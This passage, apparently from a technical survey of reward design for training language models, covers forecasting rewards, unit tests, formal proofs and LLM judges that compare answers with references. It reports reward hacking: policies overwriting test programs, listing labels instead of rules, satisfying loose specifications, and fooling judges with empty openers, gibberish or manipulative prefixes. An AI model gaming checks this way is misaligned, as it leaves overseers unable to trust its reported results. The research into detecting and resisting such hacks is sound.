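$$r_c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\operatorname{len}\big(\operatorname{LCS}(K_z^m,K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\operatorname{len}(K_z^m),\operatorname{len}(K_y^m)\big)}$$

where $M$ is the number of key points, $K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords for point $m$ in the reference, and $K_y^m$ is the sequence found in the response. LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of keywords that appears in the same order in both.

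Suppose the keywords for one point are "fever", "antibiotics" and "kidney". A response that uses them in that order scores 1, and one that swaps the first two scores 2/3. Repeating the whole series lowers the score to 3/6, because the denominator grows with the number of keywords in the response. But the formula ignores everything between the keywords, so a response that denies each of the reference's claims can score as well as one that affirms them.

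The language model also writes short Python functions that check the response's style, such as its length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the style and content scores. No judge runs during training, and the method takes 0.71% more computation than assigning random rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores on five benchmarks of open-ended requests. RLVRR reached 31.1, compared with 28.8 for a reward model and 28.3 for a judge with a checklist. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference texts gave 26.7 with the same prompts and 30.5 with ten times as many. RLVRR's lead over fine-tuning on the larger set was therefore 0.6 points, and it was 1.3 on a 7-billion-parameter model, though the researchers describe RLVRR as substantially better. Its main advantage is that it needs much less data. Some of its lead over the other rewards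 may also come from style, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference texts and language models judge several of the benchmarks.

### Forecasts that events later settle

Most questions about the future eventually get an answer. The trainer can avoid waiting for it by asking about past events from after the model's training data ended, because their outcomes are known but new to the model. The trainer gives the model only documents from before a chosen date, asks it for a probability, and scores that probability against what happened.

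The reward has to favour honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ of happening and the policy states $p$. The usual reward is the negative of the Brier score, $-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On average it comes to

$$-\big[q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\big]$$

which is highest when $p=q$. Scoring rules for which the honest forecast is the best one are "proper". A single outcome is still a noisy guide. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of rolling a die. One in six is the best forecast for a six, but whenever a six comes up, a forecast of certainty earns more. Training has to average this out over many questions.

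Rewarding a model for predicting real outcomes appears to improve its forecasts. In an early experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market and matched the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) then trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better). Before this training, it was hardly better than always answering 50%, which would score 0.25. A model seven times larger from the same family scored 0.211.

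In *Future-as-Label*, a language model still acted as a judge by reading later news to decide how each event turned out. It never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes can't depend on how the policy words a response, and the policy can't learn to exploit them.

In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic reports a similar gain from a stronger starting point. It trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions and raised its score on a Metaculus tournament from 38.6 to 45.8, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model finished slightly ahead of the general-purpose models it was compared with, including Gemini 3 Pro. Training added 3 points instead of 7 when the model had neither research gathered beforehand by other agents nor special tools for constructing a probability.

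Writing the questions is harder than scoring them. Chandak and colleagues used a model to generate free-form questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. They told the model not to include the answers, but over 40% of the questions they selected contained them. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made Qwen3-8B worse at forecasting. Training helped once they removed the leaked answers, and 10,000 questions that had passed every filter worked better than 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

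Free-form questions also need a different reward, because the policy gives both an answer and a confidence $q$ that the answer is right. Chandak and colleagues began with a version of the Brier score that gives $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $c$ of being right, a policy that states $q=c$ earns $c^2$ on average. An answer with a one-in-ten chance then earns 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence, and the model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding 1 for each right answer raises that average from 0.01 to 0.11 without changing which stated confidence earns the most. With this reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time and became more accurate. Rewarding accuracy alone left the model badly overconfident.

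GRPO itself can spoil a proper score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that dividing by the group's standard deviation changes which forecast is best. For large groups, the policy moves not towards the true probability $q(k)$ of each outcome $k$ but towards

$$\tilde q(k)=\frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation that the group's scores would have if outcome $k$ happened. Take an event with a true chance of 80%, and a group whose forecasts all lie close to 80%. Small differences between these forecasts change the Brier score four times as much if the event fails to happen as if it happens. Dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference, and the formula gives $\tilde q=0.94$. The policy was right, and the update pushes it towards overconfidence.

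In matched runs, Ye and colleagues found that the division made the model's probabilities steadily worse but barely changed how often its top choice was correct, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the damage. The remedy is to subtract the group's mean and skip the division, as Turtel, Chandak, Mantic and their colleagues had done.

*AlphaBet* also lets the policy search for its own evidence, and scores its forecast of the same event at several dates. On one benchmark this lowered the Brier score of the open model GLM-4.5-Air from 0.731 to 0.626 (the score can go as high as 2 when there are more than two possible outcomes). To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles. The trained model scored about 0.06 better, while the articles it had found improved either model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So training mostly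 improved how the policy turns evidence into probabilities, and improved its searching only a little.

Forecasting rewards don't assess the argument behind a forecast, so a policy can be rewarded for a good probability it reached for poor reasons. Chandak and colleagues excluded long written forecasts because they did not know how to grade them. The questions also become less useful over time, since a newer model may have read about the outcomes during its original training.

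### Unit tests and rules that only list answers

Programming tasks have usually already been recast so that a program can check them. The user wants a program that works, but the checker runs it on only a few inputs, so some wrong programs pass.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training. The experiment is the coding run described earlier, in which incomplete tests did little harm. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B twice on the same 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. One version was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests per task. After 400 steps, the version with the original tests had the 8.37 extra points of training reward reported earlier. On held-out problems, which Zhang scored with the larger sets of tests, it was 0.20 points behind, and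 the true gap was probably below 0.75.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed that 48% of them, over 1,300, were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set or limits on running time, so part of the extra reward was not an error. The policy did not come to write these wrong programs more often, even though they earned a reward.

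GRPO gave the policy little incentive to learn to exploit the weak tests. When a correct program and a wrong one in the same group both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favour the wrong one over the correct one. All the passing programs were false positives (wrong programs that pass) in only about 12% of the groups with any passing program. There was also no trick to learn. In the largest recurring source of these errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The weak tests left the policy's existing mistakes uncorrected, but training on them didn't teach it new ones. For 9 of the 11 recurring errors that Zhang traced, the untrained model's false positives already gave the same wrong output at least as often as the trained model's.

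The experiments used only small models, short programs and short training runs. Two other small model families gave similar results. On held-out tasks whose original tests were known to be weak, the stricter version scored 1.6 points higher in the first family, but that lead did not replicate cleanly in the others. The larger sets of tests made the training reward more accurate but improved the models' ability very little.

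Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found the opposite with the puzzles mentioned earlier, in which models listed labels instead of finding a rule. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The original checker was extensional, meaning it checked only which trains the rule picked out, so a list of statements like "train0 is eastbound" passed.

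The structural check renames every train and car, leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, and applies the same response again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. The check also catches disguised lists. In one case, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule but referred to individual cars by name.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B that differed only in which checker supplied the reward. With the extensional check, the reward and the score on the structural check rose together until about step 250. After that the reward kept climbing while the structural score stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the structural check supplied the reward, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

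The most likely reason this result differs from Zhang's is that listing labels works on every puzzle, while a wrong program that passes one task's tests is useless on the next task. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a hack spreads when the same wrong answer works on many prompts. The models and tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Larger GPT-5 models listed labels mostly on the harder puzzles. GPT-5-mini never listed them at low reasoning effort, but did so on more than 80 in 1,000 puzzles at high effort.

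Renaming works because a correct rule can't depend on names. To build a structural check for another task, a trainer needs a similar fact about that task's correct responses. Renaming would still miss a response that identified each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and shapes, which is hardly a general rule. Applying the response to trains outside the puzzle would catch this.

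In both studies the policy could only write a response and could not alter the checker. A policy that can alter its own tests may do so instead of solving the task. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) cites Countdown-Code, an environment built to separate the proxy reward from the true one. Gupta and Joshi report that policies in this environment could overwrite the test program, and that two of eight learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone.

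### Formal proof

A proof covers all inputs, not only the tested ones. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the policy writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program, the kernel, checks every step. A proof in ordinary prose would need a judge instead.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel certifies that a given proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A person, or more often a language model, has translated the problem from ordinary mathematics, and this translation (called autoformalisation when a model does it) can introduce errors that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement that looks right may mean something else. One problem in the benchmarks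 required a proof of an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the formal version left out the second part. Another contained contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used benchmarks, covering about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. Most flagged only suspicious patterns, but 398 came with a mechanical proof of an error, such as a counterexample to the theorem. Half of those 398 came from a single benchmark that stated problems as axioms, so a policy could "prove" each one by citing it.

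These faults affect training in opposite directions. If the formal statement is weaker than the intended one, the kernel accepts proofs that don't solve the intended problem. If the statement is false, no response can earn a reward, and every group sampled on that problem is wasted. To show the second effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two proving models 20 problems with proven faults, and neither model solved any. After they corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Correcting weak statements in another benchmark lowered scores, so the two kinds of fault can offset each other and leave a benchmark with a plausible total score.

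The software around the kernel can also fail. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success even when the kernel had not checked a proof, and at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on that bug.

Policies do learn to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to satisfy loose specifications without writing the intended programs. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, letting the model revise its work after seeing the verifier's errors, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Without the vulnerable tasks, the second gain is much more credible, but because the two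 runs used different tasks, the figures don't show how much of the first gain was false.

A formal statement that is too weak can go unnoticed even when no model has been trained against it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, resolved one of Paul Erdős's problems in a formal version that was easier than he intended. No one noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

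Writing formal statements used to take experts a lot of work. Tan recalls that for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalise a recent result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, a team of experts needed a month to translate just the statement of the key theorem. By December 2025 an automated pipeline had formalised solutions to about ten Erdős problems with very little human help, and He and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a model had translated. At that scale, the main difficulty is finding out which statements are wrong rather than writing them.

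Language models can help with this, but not well enough to do it alone. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between informal and formal versions of 92 problems with known faults. It found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of those it reported were real. Both models tested were much better at spotting missing conditions than outright mistranslations, which take some understanding of the mathematics to find.

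Even a slow review is practical when the problem is fixed, because a person has to compare each statement with its source only once, before training begins. Review is harder when the response itself needs translating, as when a policy answers in prose and another model turns the answer into Lean. The translation then becomes part of the grader, and its errors can depend on what the policy writes. Gupta and Joshi cite such a pipeline with a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, even though Lean had checked every proof.

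## Comparing free-form answers with a reference answer

Many questions have a trusted reference answer, but a program can't reliably check whether a free-form response matches it. Turning these questions into multiple choice or formal proofs would lose what the trainer wanted. For example, if the reference answer to a pharmacology question is "blocks sodium reabsorption in the kidney", a student could word the same answer in many ways. The grader only has to recognise that two phrases mean the same thing, without knowing any pharmacology. This is much easier than judging an answer without a reference, but language models still make mistakes when grading this way, and a policy can learn to exploit some of them.

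### How far matching rules reach

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used answer matchers on responses from a reasoning model. At least 98% of the responses the matchers accepted were correct (precision). On average, they accepted 86 to 93% of the correct responses in mathematics but only 35 to 58% in general science (recall). GPT-4o decided which responses were correct, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples.

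The simplest matcher, which compares strings, recognised 92% of correct responses on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and 78% on the harder Skywork-OR1. Two others can parse mathematical notation, and they recognised 86% and 88% on Skywork-OR1. They still fail when the match depends on the question, as when a response gives an angle as 45° and the reference is π/4. The matchers also missed more correct responses from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones, because the strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match. A matcher may therefore miss a larger share of correct responses as training improves the model.

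These false negatives fall on particular kinds of answer, so they can make the policy worse as well as slow its learning. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) took university exam questions from 48 subjects and removed the multiple-choice options, leaving a short free-form reference answer for each. When they rewarded only exact matches, the policy's accuracy fell from 26.2% after training on 20,000 questions to 16.9% after 100,000. With a language model as judge, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% over the same range. Su and colleagues blame the decline on the rigidity of exact matching but do not trace the mechanism.

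### Judges that compare two answers

The judge in that experiment receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Large general-purpose models do this well on ordinary responses. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Both also agreed strongly with people on 500 examples. However, the references were short, at about four words for the university questions and 30 to 50 words for a set of school mathematics problems. Agreement could be much lower on page-long references.

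Running a 72-billion-parameter judge on every response takes a lot of compute, so Su and colleagues trained a smaller one. They first ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions, with the large judge supplying the rewards, and kept all 160,000 responses with the judge's verdicts. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce those verdicts. Because the responses came from a policy in training, the small judge's training data included the uneven quality and messy formatting it would later have to handle.

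The judge can also give a soft reward instead of a 0 or 1. If $\pi_\phi(1)$ and $\pi_\phi(0)$ are the probabilities it assigns to its two possible outputs, the soft reward is

$$r=\frac{\pi_\phi(1)}{\pi_\phi(0)+\pi_\phi(1)}$$

If a judge gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy after training with each of three algorithms. Its accuracy before training was 15.0%. REINFORCE and RLOO are related to GRPO.

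| Algorithm | Exact match | Small judge, 0 or 1 | Small judge, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 24.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 26.3 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| GRPO | 22.6 | 25.0 | 30.3 |

Replacing the rule with a judge added 1.8 to 3.1 points, and making the reward soft added another 1.9 to 5.3. One likely reason is that soft rewards can rank the responses in a group even when the judge would reject them all. This is risky under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every response in a group is wrong, rewards of 0.01 and 0.02 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1.

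These gains may be somewhat inflated. Qwen2.5-72B graded the test answers and also supplied the small judge's training labels, so the policy could benefit from mistakes the two judges share. On benchmarks outside the training data, the small judge beat exact match by 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points on general questions.

Soft rewards also depend on how well the judge's probabilities track correctness. When Su and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge without the special training, the policy ended at 10.9% under REINFORCE and 0.3% under RLOO. They attribute this to small judges giving correct responses too little probability. That would explain slow learning, but the policy ended far below its starting point, so it probably also learned something harmful.

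### Using a judge only for the rule's rejections

Since a matcher's acceptances are nearly always right, a trainer can keep them and send only its rejections to a judge. Write $\rho_-$ and $\rho_+$ for false-negative and false-positive rates, as before, with the judge's rates measured on the responses that the rule rejects. The combined grader has

$$\rho_-^{\text{both}}=\rho_-^{\text{rule}}\,\rho_-^{\text{judge}},\qquad \rho_+^{\text{both}}=\rho_+^{\text{rule}}+(1-\rho_+^{\text{rule}})\,\rho_+^{\text{judge}}$$

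On DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, the best matcher missed 6.5% of correct responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model recovered half of those, raising recall to 96.8%. When the same model judged every response without the matcher, recall was only 77.4%, because small reasoning models can overthink easy comparisons.

According to the second formula, the hybrid's false-positive rate is essentially the judge's if the rule hardly ever accepts a wrong response. A nonsense response fails the rule and goes to the judge, so the rule gives no protection against a policy that learns to fool the judge.

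Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR with the rule alone and with three hybrids. One hybrid used the 1.5-billion-parameter judge from General-Reasoner, a 2025 project by Ma and colleagues to extend RLVR beyond mathematics. That judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The precision and recall figures cover only responses the rule had rejected. The score is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, taken at the best point of each run.

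| Grader | Judge's precision | Judge's recall | Score | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | – | – | 55.0 | No |
| Rule, then an untrained reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | No |
| Rule, then the same model fine-tuned as a judge | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | Yes |
| Rule, then General-Reasoner's judge | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | No |

The untrained judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Its lead persisted with more training, as one would expect if the rule was rejecting whole types of answer. On general-science questions, where the matcher's recall was only 47%, General-Reasoner's judge raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%.

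A hybrid can add much less training time than this. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which also consults a 1.5-billion-parameter judge only after the rule rejects a response. It gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Its developers did not report how often the judge accepts wrong responses, the figure a trainer would most want. A more accurate judge doesn't reliably bring larger gains. xVerify, a family of specialist judges, is far more accurate than a rule-based matcher, but in one comparison it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

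### A more accurate judge and a worse policy

The judge in the table's hacked run did better on both static measures after fine-tuning than before. Huang and colleagues had the judge model grade responses to 1,000 problems, kept the verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of those verdicts. During the reinforcement learning run, they had GPT-4o grade 1,000 fresh samples at each checkpoint to estimate the true reward.

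The two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the proxy reward jumped, and the true reward fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. The 55.6 in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the collapse. Training with the same judge on Skywork-OR1 gave a best score of 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule alone. With this judge on the general-science questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

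Huang and colleagues then gave the judges 13 types of nonsense or manipulation in place of real answers. Fine-tuning the judge raised the success rate of manipulative prefixes, such as an assurance that the answer is correct, from 21.7% to 35.0%. It lowered the success rate of gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the policy still learned to exploit gibberish. The untrained judge accepted single symbols 23.6% of the time, yet no policy exploited this, and the researchers suspect that their policies were not strong enough. A test like this can reveal a judge's weaknesses, but it can't predict whether a given policy will exploit them.

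### Responses with no content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B was comparing the policy's responses with reference answers, and the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They contained only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

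To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues tested several judges with ten responses that had no content, across five collections of questions. The responses included a blank space, punctuation marks and opening phrases in four languages, so every acceptance was a false positive. The last column shows how closely each judge agreed with people on ordinary responses, measured by kappa.

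| Judge | Accepted on average (%) | Worst case (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | – |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 9.7 | 87.0 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | – |
| Su and colleagues' small judge | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |

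Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted responses with no content more than four times as often. Ordinary test sets contain few such responses, so someone training a model who measures only agreement will miss the problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Part of the cause seems to be that the judge's prompt includes the question. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. A judge that sees the question may work out the answer itself, find that its answer matches the reference, and credit the response with that answer. On NaturalReasoning, a collection of open-domain questions, removing the question lowered the rate only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge may also need the question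 there to tell whether two phrases mean the same thing.

Differences in the prompt may also explain why two studies disagree about how model size affects vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest Qwen models were more vulnerable than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones. But in Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B was among the safest judges, with an average attack success rate of 1.2%. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained judges left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers.

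Asking the judge to reason first is not a reliable fix. Combined with a majority vote over five verdicts, it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Huang and colleagues argue that reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. They recommend judges trained to give a verdict directly, such as the 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, which accepted the attacks they highlight at most 1.1% of the time. In a training run with this judge, the proxy reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy did as well as with any other grader. Su and colleagues' small judge, also trained to give its verdict directly, did well too. The training matters, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave an immediate verdict in most of these tests and still accepted many of the attacks.

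### Training the judge to resist

A trainer can add contentless responses to the judge's training data. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them wrong. They added these to the 160,000 examples used to train Su and colleagues' judge. The 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data accepted the ten contentless responses 0.1% of the time on average, though none of the ten had been in its training data. Its agreement with people remained at 0.90. Zhao and colleagues did not report training a policy against this judge.

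Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for a judge's weaknesses by sampling short strings to which the judge model assigned high probability at the place where a solution should go. They kept the strings that changed its verdict from no to yes. When a string was the entire response, at least one of those found worked on over 90% of the prompts in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The strings worked less often when appended to a wrong solution, so a policy that still writes a solution has less to gain from them. In that case they succeeded 58.1% of the time on Omni-Judge, a specialist mathematics judge, and at most 23% of the time on Qwen and Gemma judges.

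They then trained a small policy (half a billion parameters) on 500 MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. After they fine-tuned the judge to reject the strings they had found, none of the 20 runs collapsed. On MATH, average false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the policy's accuracy was 19.0% instead of 15.4%.

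Empty responses made up 88% of the original judge's false positives. A line of code could reject them, but the policy might then have found another response that the judge wrongly accepted. The same judge accepted responses consisting only of "Okay," on 85% of the MATH prompts tested. Fine-tuning was more general than such a filter, since it nearly eliminated false positives from empty responses even though the search had targeted other strings.

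How far the protection extends depends on the training examples. Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned Omni-Judge on 265 strings found with Llama models. It learned to reject all of them, but on 32% of prompts at least one string found with other model families still fooled it, slightly more than before fine-tuning. Giving equal weight to nine types of string lowered this to 10%. In another test, they trained the judge on 50 strings, mostly of two types, and on almost every prompt at least one unfamiliar string then fooled it. It had apparently learned to recognise particular strings rather than to reject any response without an answer.

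The successful runs were also very short. Each graded 8,000 responses in total, while Huang and colleagues' run graded 8,192 at every step and showed hacking only after about 450 steps. The short runs therefore tested the hardened judge on a tiny share of the responses that a full training run would produce. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge, three runs produced between 96 and 191 false positives each. These counts are below the threshold for collapse, but a longer run could well have amplified them.

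How well General-Reasoner's judge works depends on the setup. When Li, Wu and Liu used it as the only grader, all five runs collapsed because the judge invented final answers for solutions that broke off before reaching one. Huang and colleagues found no hacking with the same judge, but their policy was much larger and could earn rewards by solving the problems, and the judge received only extracted answers that had already failed the rule-based check.

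### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A trainer can avoid using a judge by rewarding the policy according to how likely it is to give the reference answer after reasoning. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. The policy reads a question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$. The trainer then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability $\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$ that the policy assigns to $y^*$.

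If only one string is a correct answer, this gives the same average reward as exact matching. Under exact matching, the policy samples an answer $y$ and earns 1 if it equals $y^*$. Given the reasoning, that happens with probability $\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x,z}\big[\mathbf{1}(y=y^*)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

Suppose the policy reasons soundly 60% of the time and then gives the reference answer with probability 0.9. The other 40% of the time it makes an error and gives the reference answer with probability 0.2. Exact matching gives a reward of 1 with probability $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=0.62$, so its average reward is 0.62. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.9 for the sound reasoning and 0.2 for the rest, which also averages 0.62. Its rewards have a variance of 0.12 instead of 0.24 because they don't depend on which final answer is sampled.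 The averages would no longer be equal if the rewards were divided by a group's standard deviation, as in GRPO.

The reward here depends on the policy's own parameters, so its gradient has an extra term. Writing the average as $\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$ and applying the product rule gives the form in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), an earlier version of the paper:

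$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term makes reasoning that leads to the reference answer more likely. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with more weight when the policy was already likely to write it.

VeriFree doesn't need to keep a second model in memory, and an empty response or a stock opener earns only as much reward as the policy could get by guessing. Its drawback is that worse reasoning can earn more reward when the correct answer can be written in several ways. Suppose the reference is "1/2", and after one piece of reasoning the policy answers "0.5" with probability 0.8 and "1/2" with probability 0.15. It is right 95% of the time but earns a reward of only 0.15. Other reasoning that leads to "1/2" 40% of the time and to wrong answers otherwise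 earns 0.4, so training favors it. The second gradient term gradually teaches the policy to write "1/2", which may solve the problem for short answers in a consistent style. Gupta and Joshi conclude that VeriFree trades a judge's false positives for the false negatives of exact matching. They also note that adding equivalent answers as extra references helped only slightly.

### Long references and other wordings

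The probability of a long text is the product of its token probabilities, so a single unexpected word can bring the reward close to zero. RLPR, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses their mean instead:

$$r(y^*,z,x)=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i}\pi\big(y^*_i\mid x,z,y^*_{<i}\big)$$

If the policy gives four tokens of a five-token reference a probability of 0.9 each and the other token 0.01, the product of the probabilities is 0.007 and the mean is 0.72. The mean stays high despite the unlikely token, which is useful if that token is a synonym the policy wouldn't have chosen, but a problem if it is the name or number the question asked for. Still, Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions the mean ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a judge and 61% for a rule.

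JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, is designed for references as long as a mathematical proof. It treats the reasoning as a hidden step between question and answer, and maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the reference. In its simplest form the bound follows from Jensen's inequality:

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

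If each token of a 500-token proof has a probability of 0.9, the whole proof has a probability of about $10^{-23}$, but its logarithm is a manageable −53. The bound also changes which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy's reasoning gives the reference a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while another's always gives 0.3. The first policy scores higher under exact matching but lower under the bound (−2.36 against −1.20), because the logarithm heavily penalises reasoning that makes the reference very unlikely.

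Tang and colleagues found that JEPO did as well as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. On datasets that included proofs, it beat RLVR, which could use only the checkable part of the data. They measured this by how closely the outputs resembled the references and by the probability the model assigned to unseen references. Neither measure shows that a generated proof is valid, and a correct proof that takes a different approach from the reference could score badly on both.

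Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to stop policies from fixating on the reference's wording. They start from RLPR's reward and compare the probability of the reference with that of the policy's own answer $y$:

$$\Delta r=\max\big(r(y^*,z,x)-r(y,z,x),\,0\big)$$

The full reward is $\alpha\,r(y^*,z,x)+\beta\,\Delta r$, with the second term included only if $\Delta r$ is at most a tenth of $r(y^*,z,x)$. Since $\alpha=0.99$ and $\beta=0.01$, this bonus is at most about a thousandth of the main reward. It is also zero whenever the policy assigns its own wording a higher probability than the reference, as in the "0.5" example. The formula therefore doesn't directly reward a correct paraphrase that the policy rates as more likely than the reference, although Huang, Lin and colleagues found that their trained model gave reworded answers more probability than a model trained with RLPR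 did.

Their experiments compare most of these methods on Qwen2.5-7B and report two averages, one over six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge and another over seven benchmarks of logic puzzles, programming and writing.

| Training | Reasoning and knowledge | Logic, code and writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 18.1 |
| Rule-based RLVR | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 48.3 | – |
| VeriFree | 45.5 | 43.6 |
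| RLPR | 50.0 | 37.0 |
| DARL | 51.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 45.0 | 47.4 |

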